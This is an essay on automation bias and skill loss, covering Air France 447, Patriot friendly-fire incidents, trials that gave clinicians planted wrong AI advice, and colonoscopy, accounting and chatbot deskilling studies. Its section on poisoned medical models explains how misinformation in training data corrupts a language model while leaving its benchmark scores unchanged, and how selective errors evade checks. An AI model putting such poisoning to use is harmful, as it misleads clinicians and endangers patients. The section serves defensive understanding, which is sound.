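About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing instead of letting it run unattended. That is plausible, but correlations among 16 volunteers cannot rule out that weaker pilots are more easily distracted. The team also had no record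 of how these pilots had performed before they spent years with automation, so it inferred the loss of skill from their weak performance in the study.

### Changes in training

Before the accident, airline pilots practised stalls mainly as a demonstration. The two copilots had practised them in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, and knew a warning was coming. Both had also practised unreliable airspeed a few months before the flight. In that exercise the displayed speeds disagreed but the warning screen stayed blank, so it looked quite different from what they faced over the Atlantic.

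The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require pilots to regularly practise flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked European and US regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack. In 2012 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance that made lowering the nose the priority in stall recovery. Older training had often judged pilots by how little height they lost, which encouraged them to rely on engine power.

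In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on everyday flights when conditions were suitable. Later that year, it adopted a rule requiring simulator training in recovering from full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. Flight 447 was only one reason for the rule, since Congress had demanded better stall training after a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. European regulators introduced similar training for airline pilots from 2016.

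Hand-flying practice alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director still relies on the computer to calculate where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues doubted that flying this way kept pilots good at reading their instruments, and they recommended separate practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults. Pilots in their study who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. The BEA was similarly worried that pilots who know roughly what will go wrong in a simulator session don't experience the surprise that disrupted the crew of flight 447.

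### The manslaughter case

French courts have had to decide how much of the responsibility belongs to Airbus and Air France, the companies that prepared the crew and equipped the aircraft. Families of the victims argued that both companies knew about the probes' icing problem. The companies had begun replacing that model, and the first aircraft received its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. The European regulator had examined earlier icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory.

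According to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, Air France was accused of failing to train pilots for iced probes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about the faults and ensure that crews were trained. Both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted them, finding that they had made mistakes but that there was no proof those mistakes had caused the crash.

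The Paris appeals court reversed that decision on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum under French law. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that presiding judge Sylvie Madec held that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The appeals court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

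That wording goes further than the technical evidence, because the BEA listed the crew's control inputs among the events that led to the accident. The judge's point about the causal chain is easier to defend. Both companies relied on pilots to take over when the probes failed, and reports from earlier flights suggested that crews were not using the procedure. Both companies said they would appeal, and Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) notes that further appeals could take years and would concern points of law, not what happened in the cockpit.

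## Patriot crews and physicians who trusted a system that was wrong

The crew of flight 447 knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected. US soldiers who operated Patriot, an air and missile defence system, had no such signal during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Their equipment seemed to be working normally, but it twice shot down a friendly aircraft while defending against an enemy missile that did not exist, killing three airmen in all.

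Neither error counts as a compromise, because nobody had tampered with Patriot's software or its inputs. Both come closest to silent degradation, although the software itself was no worse than before. The US Army was using it in airspace full of friendly aircraft, conditions it was poorly suited to.

### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

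The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

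Patriot identified missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, so a Tornado starting its descent also met them. The RAF Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of an IFF reply also counted towards the classification. The RAF Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. Like the officers of the Royal Majesty,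 the airmen were relying on a device that had failed without their noticing.

Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. A reply in that form might have saved the Tornado, if the power failure had not disabled both forms.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace, and the RAF Board thought the weak connection might also have made it harder to get the missing codes. If so, the late shipment was a common-cause failure, because it deprived the crew of two separate ways of recognising a friendly aircraft.

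The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but neglected Iraq's own weapons and how to recognize false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But they did not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

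US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The RAF Board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. The Board's account is more convincing, because aircraft equipment often fails, and a battery that can mistake any friendly aircraft for a missile when its IFF is silent is itself flawed.

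### When most of the sky is friendly

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole and judged it a substantial success as missile defence. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths, so the soldiers had some reason to trust the system.

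The committee criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks, which never came. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), more than 4,000 for each of those nine missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a low rate of misidentification could make an alarm more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the system recognises every real missile but also mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong almost one time in three. In the heavy attack that the designers had in mind, with perhaps 900 missiles and 4,000 friendly sorties, the same system with the same error rate would raise less than one false alarm for 900 real ones,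 and the crew would almost always be right.

The actual proportion was similar. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

The Defense Science Board also reported that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, and that exercises had shown this before the war. The committee was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Some 60 Patriot units were watching tens of thousands of flights, which created millions of chances for even a very rare failure to kill someone.

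Hawley traces the crews' trust to the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. During the Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle every step.

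There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdowns. The Army took this as proof that the automatic mode worked, and afterwards it reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is the source for this remark, which flatters him, but the general human-factors findings he relied on were certainly available by then.

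### The F/A-18, and a safeguard that failed

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted each target checked again before any launch. They ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire even while it stayed in automatic mode.

On 2 April 2003, a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to its carrier from the Karbala area in central Iraq. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile where there was none. The tactical director, the officer who coordinated the batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The Patriot missile's own radar seeker found no ballistic missile in the area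 and locked on to White's aircraft.

Other accounts describe the last human decision differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Lewis (2018), an analyst at CNA, a US research organisation that does work for the Navy, writes in *AI and Autonomy in War* that the system recommended the target and an operator approved it, despite information that it was not a missile. Lewis calls this overconfidence in the system.

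Hawley's version explains the most, because interference would account for trained operators mistaking an aircraft for something much faster, which Central Command's summary left unexplained. He was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, though, and had no part in the official inquiry. If he is right, the officer's mistake had less to do with trusting a recommendation than with losing track of what mode the system was in, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. The standby order gave people a veto over the launch. But it also made that mistake easier, because the routine "ready" command would now fire a missile.

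In Central Command's account, everyone involved became more confident that the missile was real as the second battery and the command centre reported it too. Agreement between two batteries is good evidence against a fault in one of them, but much weaker evidence against a flaw in their shared design or interference affecting both. The same limit applied to agreement between the Royal Majesty's radar map and paper chart.

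An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had followed their training. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### What the Army changed

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio to connect battalions with higher headquarters and better software for identifying aircraft. Instructors also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, and the Air Force took over the authority to approve launches. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when an exercise departed from its script.

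Later Army doctrine, described in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, requires crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. They may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode, and usually do. Crews can apply the aircraft rule only after the Patriot system has classified the target, so the rule would not have protected the Tornado, which the system misclassified as an anti-radiation missile.

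Nobody can say how the same soldiers would have judged the same radar tracks without Patriot's classification. Medical researchers can test something similar by deliberately giving physicians wrong advice and comparing the results.

### Radiologists and planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that trial, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

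| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 percentage points. All three groups departed from a correct suggestion about one time in five (middle column), so they were not simply copying.

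The figures probably overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. The trial did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and good suggestions may have raised the middle column above what they would have scored alone, widening the gap. The 30% error rate was also artificial, which could have affected the results in either direction. Radiologists have more reason to grow suspicious when errors are this frequent, and almost none when a product is wrong once in a hundred cases.

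A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had a partly contrary result. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI gave false positives, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

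The two studies tested different kinds of AI advice, which could explain this. A mark on a scan gives an expert something specific to examine and reject, whereas a BI-RADS suggestion is an assessment of the whole image. But with only nine readers divided into three levels of experience, one or two unusually careful experts could also have produced the result, so it would be rash to conclude that experts are safe.

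False reassurance may be harder to resist than a false alarm, because it gives the person reading a scan nothing specific to look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the AI failed to flag mammograms that showed cancer. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Their gazes at those cases were also shorter, with fewer fixations. This suggests that many of them may never have looked properly at the evidence of cancer, let alone weighed it and decided against it.

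### Physicians who knew about the risk

A more recent trial tested physicians who, unlike the radiologists, had been given a particular reason to doubt the software. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited doctors in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

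The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor belonged to graded the answers. *Trust or Verify*, the trial protocol, lists an enrolment of 50, and the published results cover 44 doctors, 22 in each group.

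Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly false advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). The false advice covered only three of the six cases, so the harm in those cases was presumably larger than the average suggests. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with false advice was about 23 points.

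Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of easy and hard images would be. But it is a single small trial, and the doctors worked from written cases, so they could not examine patients or order tests. No group worked without AI, so the 14 points measure the difference between good and bad advice. The trial also did not compare trained with untrained doctors, so the training may have helped a great deal, even though it did not fully protect them from bad advice.

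Doctors may find language models harder to disregard than older diagnostic software because the models give fluent reasons for their answers. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Qazi and colleagues did not isolate the effect either, because all the doctors in their study received advice from the same model.

In a follow-up study, Sheikh, Alizai and other researchers randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to test a behavioural nudge meant to make them match their scrutiny of each recommendation to its accuracy. The study again used six cases, this time with ChatGPT-5.1.

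### Poisoned medical models

In all these trials, the researchers planted the errors and knew where they were. An attacker who corrupts a medical language model would also plant errors, but without telling anyone. One way is to add false statements to the text the model learns from, which is called poisoning the training data.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, tested data poisoning on models they trained for the purpose. Replacing one in every 100,000 training tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical errors.

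The corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on the standard tests that developers use to compare medical models. A hospital choosing a product by those scores would see no difference. These tests sample a broad range of medical knowledge, so a model can do well on them while being wrong about the few subjects an attacker targets.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compared a model's statements with a separate database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful content. The check does not depend on the model, but it can only cover relationships that someone has entered in the database.

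The experiment shows that such an attack is feasible, but not that anyone has carried one out against a model in clinical use. Alber and colleagues measured what the models wrote and did not test how doctors responded to it. Qazi's trial gives some reason to expect that doctors would miss many of the errors, although it involved false recommendations in half the cases and a real attacker would probably insert errors less often.

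### What disagreement can reveal

If doctors cannot rely on test scores, they have to judge the system by its answers. But a rule that is sensible while the system works becomes disastrous once the system is compromised.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether a scan shows a tumour, yes or no. Working alone, the doctor is right 80% of the time. The AI is right 95% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

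0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23

of cases, or 23%. The AI is the one that is right in 0.19 of that 0.23, or about 83% of the disagreements. A doctor who always defers to it will be right 95% of the time, so deferring makes sense.

Now suppose that an attacker cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%. The two disagree in

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50

of cases, and the AI is right in only 0.10 of that 0.50, or 20%. The doctor should now overrule it nearly every time. One who keeps deferring will be right only half the time, which is much worse than working alone.

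Until biopsies or other results come back, the doctor can see how often they disagree with the AI, but not how accurate it is. Over 20 scans, they should expect four or five disagreements with a working AI and ten with the compromised one. If the doctor raises the alarm at nine or more disagreements, they will raise it falsely in about 2% of 20-scan batches with a working AI, and correctly in about 75% with the compromised one. This check gives a useful warning and takes very little effort, provided the doctor records their own judgement before looking at the AI's.

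A doctor who sees the AI's answer first loses most of this signal. If the doctor then drops three out of every four objections they would otherwise have had, which is plausible given the results for inexperienced radiologists, disagreements fall to about 6% of cases with a working AI and about 12% with a compromised one. Over 20 scans, that is a difference between roughly one disagreement and two or three, which nobody would notice.

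The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because the same images are often difficult for both people and software. In the extreme case, where the working AI is wrong only on scans that the doctor also gets wrong, they disagree in just 15% of cases, and the AI is right in all of them. A doctor with that experience would learn to defer to the AI whenever they disagreed.

Counting disagreements can expose an AI that has become much worse, but a selective attacker is harder to catch. Suppose the AI keeps its 95% accuracy on most scans but is always wrong on the 2% that the attacker has chosen. Overall disagreement rises only from 23% to about 24%, and a doctor would need thousands of scans to detect that reliably. Because counting cannot expose an AI that is wrong only where it matters, the doctor's protection is to give weight to each disagreement in a serious case, even though the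 AI has usually been right before.

People who form a judgement first may still not stand by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms on their own and then reassessed them with AI. They changed some ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The AI is meant to help radiologists revise ratings after a second look at the image, but becoming more confident without that second look is risky because a corrupted system could produce the same reassurance.

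A radiologist can look at the image before the AI's answer appears. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, no wider picture of the airspace, and a display that already showed the aircraft as a missile. Telling the crew to use their own judgement would have achieved little unless they also had other information to base it on.

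## What endoscopists, accountants and chatbot users could do once the tool was gone

The physicians in those trials made mistakes while they still had the software. Someone who loses it has to do the job without help, possibly for the first time in years. Researchers have studied this in doctors who look for growths in the bowel, accountants whose employer dropped a program they relied on, and volunteers who had used a chatbot for about ten minutes. There are signs that all three groups did worse unaided than they otherwise would have. There are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

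People who do worse once a tool is gone may have lost a skill, as seems to have happened to the airline pilots who struggled to navigate without a flight computer. They may never have learned it, because they had the tool from their first day at work. They may still have the skill but try less hard because they are used to quick answers. Or the interruption itself may break their concentration for a few minutes.

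| Reason for doing worse | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | The person did the task well before using the tool, now does it badly even when trying hard, and improves again with practice |
| Skill never acquired | The person never did the task well alone and needs teaching |
| Lost motivation | The same person does well once enough is at stake |
| Shock of interruption | Performance recovers within minutes, or does not drop if the person has warning |

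### Fewer adenomas after the software arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas found, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

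Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

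The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If the software caused all of it, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

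The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had acquired the skill. Shock is also unlikely, because the software was off for whole days at a time. That leaves lost skill and reduced effort. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, especially as the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Reduced effort seems more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was helping, but this doesn't show that the habit carries over to days when the software is off.

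### What else changed that winter

This assumes that the software caused the fall. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that, because something else that changed at the same time could have caused it.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The number of these examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients who would otherwise have waited longer may have been less likely to have adenomas. Comparing why patients were referred in each period would help check this, but the reason was missing for 35% of the patients examined without AI in the first period and 40% in the second.

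Age gives an idea of how much the two groups of patients would have to differ to explain the 6-point fall in the detection rate. It was the strongest recorded predictor, with doctors finding adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, a gap of 20.8 points. For age alone to explain the fall, the share of older patients would have to drop by 29 percentage points (6 / 20.8), but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The proportion of men, who have more adenomas than women, rose, which should have pushed the detection rate up. An unrecorded difference between the groups could still explain the result, but it would have to matter about as much as age and affect more than a quarter of the patients, or several smaller differences would have to add up.

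The AI-assisted examinations are harder to reconcile with deskilling. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had become less watchful only on days without AI, the rate on AI days should have stayed at its old level or risen. A lower rate both with and without AI looks more like a change in the patients, although the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be chance.

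Budzyń and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same numbers, suggesting that earlier trials might have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had also grown used to it and did worse than usual without it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) replied that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial had used AI before.

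Zhou also pointed out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. A doctor who hurries this part finds fewer adenomas. It is also unclear whether the trial randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI. If staff influenced which patients came on which day, the two groups could differ in ways that adjusting for age and sex would not remove.

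*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, made in letters to the journal, that a real loss of skill should also have lowered two secondary measures, neither of which fell significantly. Neither result is strong evidence against a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

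The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, which dropped 12 percentage points from 39.7%. A rate that high over three months probably includes some luck, so it would tend to come down anyway, as the researchers acknowledged.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but disputed its meaning. In correspondence the journal published as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they proposed that doctors had reallocated their skill. A doctor who leaves the frame-by-frame search to the software may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. The group saw no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. But for a patient examined without AI, a missed adenoma is equally dangerous whether the doctor's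 attention has lapsed or moved elsewhere.

Two other correspondents, Levartovsky and Kopylov, noted that the detection rate did not count sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed in their reply that the effect might be larger if the rate included them, since these lesions take more concentration to find. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for properly designed trials to test whether the effect is real.

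### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. (Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which a doctor can judge by eye without waiting for laboratory results.

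| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, but its own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it. A modest decline would be consistent with both results, but they use different measures, so a close comparison is unreliable.

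Pedersen and colleagues offered another way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, so the decline might disappear once the software is gone. On average, the experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase took place about four months after those in the AI phase. If these doctors did badly in their first week without AI and then recovered, the average for the phase might not show it.

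A simpler explanation is that these doctors may never have relied on the AI, and so had nothing to recover from when it was gone. It did not improve their detection while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues thought some might have disliked the software and used it half-heartedly. We therefore can't learn much from these doctors about how losing a tool affects people who relied on it.

Evidence from doctors who, like the Poles, alternated between working with and without AI also doesn't show a decline. Okumura and colleagues followed such doctors for three years. *Reply to Henry and East*, which defends that study, reports that unaided detection held up and that the doctors best at detection kept their improved performance when the AI was off. It still urges caution, because three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could mask some loss.

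Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill of working without it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and after its removal they did no worse than at the start. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. But doctors early in their careers would normally improve over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, so the flat result could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees taught with AI later did better colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, but they studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced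 that result.

The Polish study remains a reasonable warning, but the case that AI deskills doctors in colonoscopy is weaker now than when the study came out. The rate on AI days, the change in the waiting list and the later results all count against deskilling. A temporary lapse of attention among doctors who rely on the software is still quite possible.

### An accounting process nobody could do by hand

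Doctors can check their skill by counting the adenomas they find, but most offices have no comparable measure, so workers there can lose a skill without the loss appearing in any figures.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish company of almost 1,000 employees that provided IT and financial services. For more than a decade, its accountants had used a specialised program to manage fixed assets, the equipment and other property a company keeps for years. In 2015, although the old program still worked, management chose to replace both it and the general accounting system with a single new system that did not automate fixed assets by default.

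The work is harder than it may sound. Suppose a company buys a machine for €60,000 and spreads the cost over five years, at €12,000 a year. If it sells the machine after two and a half years for €25,000, the accountant has to work out that the machine was still worth €30,000 on the books and record a loss of €5,000. The accountant must do this for every asset the company owns, follow the tax rules, and correct the records whenever the company buys, sells or scraps an asset. Accountants can also be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare.

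After the switch, the accountants had to do these calculations themselves and thought they were likely to make mistakes. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a later article on the case, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) concluded that the accountants, and therefore the company, could no longer carry out the process without the old program.

Nobody had noticed the loss of skill because, as long as the program produced the reports, nobody had to do the task by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which reliance on a program makes both the staff and the organisation complacent. People then pay less attention to the process, stop keeping up their skills and check the output less carefully. As they understand less, they rely on the program more. One accountant told them that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

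*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, takes nearly the opposite view. It calls deskilling the most visible of three ways AI can harm a learner's skills, because a person who once passed an assessment now does worse on it. Both views can be right, since medical trainees sit assessments, while this company apparently had no reason to test whether its accountants could still do what the software did for them. A manager in that position will underestimate the cost of dropping the software, because the lost skill doesn't appear in any budget.

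The work recovered because the accountants relearned it on the job. They calculated depreciation by hand, which typically means in a spreadsheet such as Excel, and rebuilt procedures that the program had followed automatically. The new system also allowed some custom automation. Fixed-asset accounting leaves time for relearning, because a depreciation entry can usually wait a day.

The case has no measurements of skill before or after the change. It rests on 18 interviews with 16 people, conducted afterwards, between November 2016 and April 2017. In the first round of 13 interviews, only three people brought up the old program, and only two of those worked directly on fixed assets. The researchers also interviewed the product manager and the founder of the company that sells the program, who have an interest in describing the task as difficult.

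Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that the accountants had lost expertise over ten years of automation. That is probably true of some of them, but anyone who joined during that time may never have done the calculations by hand. Interviewing the accountants afterwards can't reliably show whether they had forgotten the work, had never learned it, or were annoyed at having to do tedious work again. The distinction made little difference to the company on the first day, but it matters for recovery, because someone who has forgotten a procedure can usually relearn it faster than a newcomer can learn it.

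### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The studies of the Polish doctors and the Finnish accountants had no comparison group that worked through the same period without the tool. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that included one, with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and harder ones with up to three steps. Roughly half had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right result at once. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone faced the same three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and knew that wrong answers and skips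 would not affect their pay. The session took about 13 minutes.

The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions with 201 people. The table gives results for the final three problems, after the assistant was removed.

| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
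| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass this test without knowing any fractions. The test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept weak solvers like those removed from the control group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by screening everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The gap in correct answers then shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping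 was not.

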